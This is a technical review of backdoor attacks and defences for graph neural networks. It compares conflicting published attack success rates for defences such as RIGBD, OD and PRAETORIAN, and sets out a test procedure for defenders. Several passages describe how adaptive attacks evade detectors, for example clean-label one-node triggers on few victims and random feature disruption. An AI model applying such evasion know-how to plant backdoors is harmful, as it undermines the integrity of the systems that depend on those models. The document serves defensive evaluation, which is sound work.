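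Triggers in the test graph also complicate the comparison. Half of the test nodes carry triggers, and some of the nodes counted as clean are within two steps of a trigger. When Yang and colleagues tested an attack built specifically against PRAETORIAN, the undefended model had a clean accuracy of 71.56% and the defended one 68.07%. A model trained on the clean graph scored only 66.15% on the same poisoned test graph. The defence therefore appears to lower clean accuracy by 3.49 percentage points or raise it by 1.92, depending on which model is the baseline. Researchers should train the baseline on the clean graph with the same split, labels and tuning, then score every model on the same test graph, with and without triggers.

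### Choosing a setting without knowing whether there is an attack

A defender can start by deciding how much accuracy protection is worth. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary predictions and $\delta$ the share of them that the defence turns into errors. Let $q$ be the probability of an attack, $M$ the number of nodes the attacker would give triggers, $\Delta$ the expected reduction in ASR, and $R$ the number of ordinary errors that do as much harm as one successful trigger. The defence is worthwhile if

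$$\delta<\frac{q\,M\,\Delta\,R}{N}.$$

Suppose a bank classifies 100,000 customers and estimates a 5% chance that an attacker will try to disguise 500 fraudulent accounts. If the defence lowers the ASR by 90 points, it prevents 22.5 successful disguises on average. If each disguise would do as much harm as 50 ordinary errors, the bank should accept a loss of up to about 1.1 points of clean accuracy. The inputs are guesses, but the bank can use them to set a limit before it sees any results.

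The next step is to measure the loss on trusted data, such as a random sample of nodes whose labels and neighbours experts have checked. If 5% of nodes are ones that only one of two models classifies correctly, the standard error of the difference in the models' accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.05/n}$ for a sample of $n$ nodes. That is 1.4 percentage points with 270 nodes and 0.5 with 2,000, so a defender needs around 2,000 nodes to recognise a loss of one point. The sample should include extra nodes from small classes and extra nodes with few neighbours, so that the defender can score these groups separately.

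Strengthening a setting like $\lambda$ lowers both the ASR and accuracy, so the defender can choose the strongest value within the limit. The effect of the flagged share is less predictable, as GTA's jump at 10% shows, so the defender can plant several kinds of trigger in a trusted part of the graph and measure both the ASR and the loss of accuracy. For PRAETORIAN's minimum group size, Yang and colleagues suggest setting the highest acceptable false positive rate and choosing the smallest minimum that meets it on clean calibration data. The defender should repeat the check when the data change.

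Without trusted data, ordinary validation can favour a backdoored model over a defended one. Suppose 10 of 270 validation nodes are poisoned, with triggers attached and wrong labels. The undefended model reproduces all ten wrong labels and a perfect defence reproduces none, so the defence appears to lose 3.7 points of accuracy even though it harms no clean nodes. Excluding suspected nodes when scoring both models reduces this bias, but it also hides any harm to clean nodes among them. Fixing the settings in advance and using a method that can abstain is therefore safer than tuning on the recorded labels.

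Published results would help more with this choice if they showed the whole curve of ASR against lost accuracy, along with the accuracy lost on a clean graph and in the target class. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* lists ranges for CoGBD's two reconstruction weights, temperature and $\lambda$ that allow 8,910 combinations, but it gives no rule for choosing among them without knowing the ASR.

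## Testing a defence: conflicting results and adaptive attackers

Most published results for a defence come from the researchers who designed it. When competing groups re-ran several older defences to compare them with their own, they often measured a very different ASR for the same defence, attack and graph.

### The same defences in three papers

Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* all report results for RIGBD, OD, Prune and GNNGuard against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four standard graphs. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 75% in every test, so all three groups had working attacks. The table gives the ASR with the defence in place for eight of the tests.

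| Defence | Attack | Graph | Zhang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD | DPGBA | Cora | 0.01% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
| RIGBD | GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| OD | GTA | Cora | 0.04% | 59.56% | 98.49% |
| OD | GTA | OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Prune | DPGBA | OGB-arxiv | 90.47% | 0.16% | 90.86% |
| GNNGuard | DPGBA | Cora | 85.61% | 89.37% | 18.09% |
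| GNNGuard | UGBA | PubMed | 98.97% | 19.95% | 8.26% |
| GNNGuard | UGBA | Flickr | 96.93% | 0.00% | 97.83% |

A defender choosing among these methods would pick a different one depending on which paper they read. The next table shows the remaining ASR, averaged over all twelve combinations of attack and graph.

| Defence | Zhang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues |
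|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 5.1% | 65.1% |
| OD | 31.1% | 42.7% | 56.3% |
| GNNGuard | 60.1% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| Prune | 66.2% | 48.7% | 73.7% |

RIGBD is the best of the four in two papers and the third best in the other, where GNNGuard comes first. Each group also found its own method the most effective. Over the same twelve combinations, CoGBD left an average of 0.4% in its designers' tests and PRAETORIAN 0.6% in theirs. Neither method appears in the other two papers, so there is no second measurement of either. The re-runs of RIGBD, OD and Prune come closest to independent replications, but competitors did them.

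Some results are consistent across all three papers, so a defender can rely on them more than on any single paper's averages. OD failed against DPGBA on every graph, with an ASR of at least 90%, and Prune failed against UGBA on every graph, with an ASR of at least 91%. OD stopped GTA and UGBA on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where the highest ASR was 2.12%. RIGBD stopped UGBA on the same two graphs.

### How much the number of victims explains

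Yang and colleagues poisoned a quarter as many victims on Cora and PubMed as the other two groups. All three used the same numbers on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, so we can check whether the papers' results agree more closely when the numbers match. The table counts two results as agreeing if they are within ten percentage points.

| Papers compared | Flickr and OGB-arxiv | Cora and PubMed |
|---|---|---|
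| Zhang and colleagues, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 20 of 24 (same number of victims) | 13 of 24 (same number) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues | 18 of 24 (same number) | 6 of 24 (different numbers) |

The papers' results agree less on the two small graphs even when the number of victims is the same, and they agree least when the numbers differ. The number of victims therefore probably explains part of the conflict. GNNGuard's results against DPGBA fit this explanation well. The three papers report ASRs within nine points of one another on Flickr and on OGB-arxiv, but on Cora the ASR was 18% with 10 victims and over 85% with 40.

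It doesn't explain the conflicting results for RIGBD. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, Yang and colleagues' results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues in 16 of 18 tests of the other three defences, but in only two of six tests of RIGBD. Yang and colleagues report an average ASR of 48% for RIGBD on these graphs, compared with almost zero in the original paper.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to the strength of the attack. In one test with UGBA, they cut the number of victims from 40 to 10 and lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and the ASR under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Zhang and colleagues had already varied the number of victims alone. With 10 DPGBA victims on Cora, RIGBD found 90% of them and the ASR was 0.05%.

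### Trigger edges and the wrong target class

Yang and colleagues also suggest that densely connected triggers survive RIGBD's random edge dropping because enough edges remain in each round to keep the backdoor active. Their DPGBA triggers on OGB-arxiv have three edges, which leaves RIGBD with fewer informative rounds and could account for some of the 61.48% ASR there. But the ASR was 75.48% on Cora, where the triggers have a single edge, the easiest case for RIGBD.

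Very small triggers are another possible cause. By RIGBD's printed formula, a two-layer detector can't detect a lone trigger node attached by one edge. Yet when Zhang and colleagues tested one-node UGBA triggers, RIGBD found 84% of the victims on Cora, 94% on PubMed and 93% on OGB-arxiv, and the ASR was at most 0.44%. Either their code differs from the formula or the detector finds these victims in some other way. If the code differs, anyone who implements the printed formula will get a weaker detector. This explanation is only a guess, and it doesn't fit all the results, because Yang and colleagues found that RIGBD stopped UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where they say UGBA often uses just one trigger node per victim.

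The clean accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD may have picked the wrong target class and then unlearned correct labels. One clean node at the top of the ranking is enough to cause this. In their runs on PubMed, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points across four attacks, while the ASR of UGBA and DPGBA stayed above 95%. If RIGBD had merely missed the victims, clean accuracy would not have dropped. In the original paper, clean accuracy on PubMed never fell by more than 0.9 points. A list of the nodes RIGBD flagged would settle the question, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

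### Tuning and filtering at test time

OD's results on the small graphs may depend on when the defender applies the filter. Yang and colleagues, unlike Zhang and Dai, don't filter the test graph, so even a perfect filter would lower the ASR only to the rate at which the triggers fool a clean model.

That rate would have to be extremely high to explain GTA's ASR of 98.49% on Cora, which is slightly above the 97.87% without a defence. OD may instead have missed most of the triggers. Filtering before training was enough to stop GTA completely on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. A re-run that reports OD's recall and applies the filter both ways would distinguish between the two explanations. RIGBD doesn't filter the test graph in any version, so this difference can't explain its results.

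Some of the averages may also combine runs where OD failed completely with runs where it succeeded completely. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports an ASR of exactly 40.00% for GTA under OD on PubMed, which is what five runs would average if OD failed completely in two and succeeded completely in three. The 59.56% on Cora would fit three failures with an ASR of about 99% each. If OD fails on about half of all poisoned graphs, five runs are too few to measure its success rate. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.04% and 98.49%. If each run had an even chance of failing, the probability of one group seeing five successes and another seeing five failures would be about one in a thousand.

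The groups also tuned the methods differently. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tuned every method on validation data. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* lists the settings it tried for CoGBD but gives little detail on those for the rival defences. If validation nodes carry no triggers, tuning rewards only clean accuracy, which favours settings that defend weakly. But this can't fully explain Yang and colleagues' results, because OD and Prune each lowered clean accuracy by about 24 points under GTA on OGB-arxiv, and tuning for clean accuracy should have ruled out such settings.

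The results for Prune against DPGBA probably conflict because the papers use different versions of the attack. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* seems to use the version without the added similarity term, since its DPGBA trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv hardly resemble their neighbours, and Prune would easily cut the edges of such nodes. But in the same paper's Flickr results, the trigger nodes of DPGBA and GTA match their neighbours equally badly, and Prune stopped GTA but left DPGBA at 91.67%. Averaging similarity over all trigger nodes may hide the similarity across the edge to the victim, which is the only edge that matters.

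Researchers could answer most of these questions if they published their poisoned graphs. Two groups could then run RIGBD on the same files and compare the flagged nodes one by one.

### Attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the defence being tested, so it is a harder test than the attacks above, which were not designed to defeat the newer defences. Yang and colleagues built five adaptive attacks against PRAETORIAN and ran all the tests themselves. Each attack weakens at least one of PRAETORIAN's two scores or the step that turns the scores into a list of suspects.

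The most successful small attack uses one-node triggers on victims whose labels are correct. The detector has no other trigger nodes from which to predict a lone one, and hiding that node barely changes the prediction for a victim that already belongs to the target class. The table shows the ASR on Cora before and after the defence for clean-label variants of two attacks and for a combination of both.

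| Attack | 10 victims | 20 victims | 40 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA variant | 53.74% → 18.09% | 70.87% → 15.83% | 66.96% → 0.44% |
| UGBA variant | 92.18% → 6.76% | 90.31% → 4.18% | 93.69% → 0.44% |
| Combination | 21.57% → 13.91% | 38.44% → 9.22% | 31.74% → 6.87% |

More victims make the attack easier to detect. For the DPGBA variant, PRAETORIAN found 28% of the victims when there were 10 and 60.5% when there were 40. Adding a second trigger node has an even larger effect. With 10 victims, it raised recall to 98% and cut the ASR to 0.09%. The defence is therefore weak against a narrow range of attacks, those with few victims and tiny triggers, but an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would naturally choose these.

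The combined attack is weak to begin with, and with 10 victims PRAETORIAN cuts its success rate by only about a third, to 13.91%. We can't tell how much of that remainder comes from poisoning, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the same triggers fool a clean model. They suggest checking nodes again when the model is in use, because a one-node trigger then has to change the prediction for a node outside the target class, which should make its influence visible.

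Random disruption adds noise to the trigger nodes' features, which makes them hard to predict from one another. It also spreads the backdoor over many victim nodes, so none of them needs much influence. On Cora, some of these attacks kept an ASR of 80% or more after the defence, and some did so with little loss of clean accuracy.

This attack needs many extra nodes. The largest setting tested on Cora has 160 victims with 100 trigger nodes each, which adds 16,000 nodes to a training graph of about 2,200. That would be easy to notice. Yang and colleagues propose simple checks on the number of neighbours but don't test them. On larger graphs the addition would be less obvious, since 16,000 nodes would be about 12% of the OGB-arxiv training graph and a tiny fraction of a large social network. The noise should also make the nodes easier to detect with OD, which flags unusual features, so combining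 OD with PRAETORIAN might defend against this attack. Nobody has published a test of that combination against it.

The white-box tests used two attackers with different knowledge of the defence. The first knew only the type of network the detector uses and tried to make trigger nodes look ordinary to it. PRAETORIAN cut this attacker's ASR from 72.26% to 2.96%. The second had a full copy of the defence, ran it on candidate triggers and kept those with the highest ASR after the defence. PRAETORIAN cut this attacker's ASR from 98.09% to zero. In the second test, the initial detection missed two of a trigger's three nodes but caught the third, which PRAETORIAN used to find the others.

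The ASR of zero is limited evidence that the defence can resist an adaptive attacker. If every candidate has an ASR of zero after the defence, the attacker can't tell which came closest to working, so the search has no guide for improving them. The search also kept the trigger nodes fixed and changed only their features and the edges between them. It didn't combine knowledge of the defence with one-node triggers, correct labels and few victims, the conditions in which Yang and colleagues' other tests had already shown the defence to be weak.

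In one of the two remaining attacks, the triggers in the training data are weaker than those the attacker uses later. PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from between 73% and 91% to zero in all five settings, although in one of them it found only 65% of the victims. It also almost completely stopped the other attack, the one with several target classes described earlier. None of the five attacks relies on feature triggers alone.

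### Who tests the other defences

Yu and colleagues also tested DShield against five adaptive attacks they designed and concluded that none bypasses it. These include the pairs of attacks described earlier and attacks by someone who knows how DShield works.

To evade DShield, a dirty-label attacker would need victims that a model trained without labels already places close to the target class. A clean-label attacker would need a trigger that doesn't make the model rely on the same few features for every victim. Both changes should weaken the backdoor, because they give the model less reason to learn the trigger. But an attacker could instead simply poison more than half of a class.

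Zhang and colleagues varied the number of victims, the size of the trigger and the number of edges when they tested RIGBD, but they didn't optimise an attack against it. No one has tested CoGBD with an attack optimised against it either.

A defence's results depend heavily on who designs the attacks used to test it. Prune and OD were proposed by researchers who wanted to break them, and did. PRAETORIAN and DShield were tested against attacks built by their own designers, who wanted the defences to succeed, and those attacks mostly failed, except for random disruption. RIGBD's near-perfect results lasted until other groups developed SPEAR and BA-Logic. Results for PRAETORIAN, DShield and CoGBD are therefore provisional until researchers who want to break them have tried.

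### Graphs that a model learns in stages

Standard tests use a model trained once on one graph, but many systems are updated as new data arrive. In graph continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks, each with its own classes, using methods that help it avoid forgetting earlier ones. In *BadGCL*, Li and colleagues study what happens to a backdoor if the attacker plants it during the first task and does not intervene again.

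When Li and colleagues tested eight existing attack methods on CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, over 35 tasks, the ASR declined as the model learned new tasks. However, BadGCL shows that regular updates are not a defence in themselves. Its trigger is designed so that learning the backdoor changes the model in much the same way as learning the first task does, so methods that keep the model from forgetting the first task also preserve the backdoor. Li and colleagues report that the backdoor lasted through later tasks on four benchmarks and remained effective against the existing defences they tried.

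The attacker has more power here than in the usual setting, because during the first task they can change the training procedure and the model's weights as well as the data. Screening the data for suspicious nodes can't repair weights that the attacker has already altered, so a defender who receives such a model would have to retrain it on screened data. The poisoned nodes also belong to the first task, so a detector that examines only the newest data will miss them.

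ASR is also harder to interpret in this setting. Li and colleagues use two protocols. In one, the model knows which task a node belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes. With two classes per task, random guessing would put half of the nodes with triggers into the target class. In the other, the model chooses among all the classes it has learned so far, so the rate expected from guessing falls with every new task, which could explain some of the decline in an attack's ASR. Researchers should therefore measure the ASR after every task and compare it with the ASR of a model that has learned the same tasks without poison.

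### Nodes that consist of text

The standard tests also let the attacker set feature values directly, which is unrealistic when the features come from text. In the OGB-arxiv tests in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, SPEAR can change five of a paper's 128 averaged word-embedding values without changing the rest. An author editing an abstract can't do that, because replacing one word in a 150-word text changes all 128 values, each by 1/150 of the difference between the two words' embeddings.

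Subgraph attacks have a similar problem. Their generators produce feature vectors for new nodes, but someone who adds a fake paper to a real citation network has to write a title and abstract whose average word embedding is close to the desired vector. Published results on OGB-arxiv may therefore overestimate how well these attacks would work in practice. They could also miss more effective attacks, such as a recurring phrase that a language model picks up but an average of word embeddings blurs. A defender whose nodes consist of text should plant triggers in the text and then compute the features in the usual way.

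### A test procedure

A defender can test a method on a trusted graph before relying on it for an untrusted one. The following steps address these problems.

1. **Start with the clean graph.** Train an ordinary model and a defended model on it, using the same labels and settings. Record how many nodes the defence flags and how much accuracy it loses.

2. **Use several kinds of trigger.** GTA, UGBA and DPGBA cover subgraph triggers that look odd, resemble the victim or resemble the graph as a whole. SPEAR covers feature triggers. Add one-node triggers and triggers with several edges to the victim, since these affect detectors in different ways.

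3. **Vary the number of victims and nothing else.** On a small graph, 4, 10 and 40 are sensible choices. Four is below PRAETORIAN's minimum group size, and 40 may outnumber the clean nodes in a class.

4. **Repeat the tests with correct labels.** Choose victims that already belong to the target class, and include an attack designed for this setting, because dirty-label attacks often become weak when the labels are correct.

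5. **Apply filters both ways.** Measure the ASR with the filter only before training and with the filter on the test graph as well.

6. **Let someone else attack the defence.** Give a person who didn't design it the full method and a fixed amount of computing time. They should first show that their attack beats a deliberately weakened version of the defence, because otherwise a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. They also need a finer measure than ASR, such as the average probability of the target class, so that they can see progress while the ASR is still zero.

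7. **Use enough random seeds.** A defence that fails completely on one poisoned graph in ten will pass five runs without a failure 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Report the worst run and the number of failed runs along with the average.

8. **Compare the ASR with a clean model's.** Attach the same triggers to the same test nodes and run the model from step 1 on them. Leave out nodes that really belong to the target class.

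The comparison in the last step can be written as

$$\text{excess ASR}=\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}.$$

For DPGBA on Cora, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.72% without a defence and 34.72% on a model trained without any triggers, so poisoning added 63 points. A defence that lowers the ASR to 35% has undone the poisoning, but about a third of the attacks still succeed. To reach 1%, the model must also learn to resist the trigger itself. The defender should report both the ASR and its excess over the rate for the model trained without triggers, since a disguised fraudster does the same damage whether or not poisoned training data contributed.

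The whole programme is feasible. Six attacks, each tested with three different numbers of victims and 29 seeds, make 522 runs. PRAETORIAN takes about 27 minutes per run on OGB-arxiv, so the full set would take just under ten days on one graphics card. At the speed Yang and colleagues report for their faster version, it would take about 14 hours, not counting the time needed to generate the triggers.
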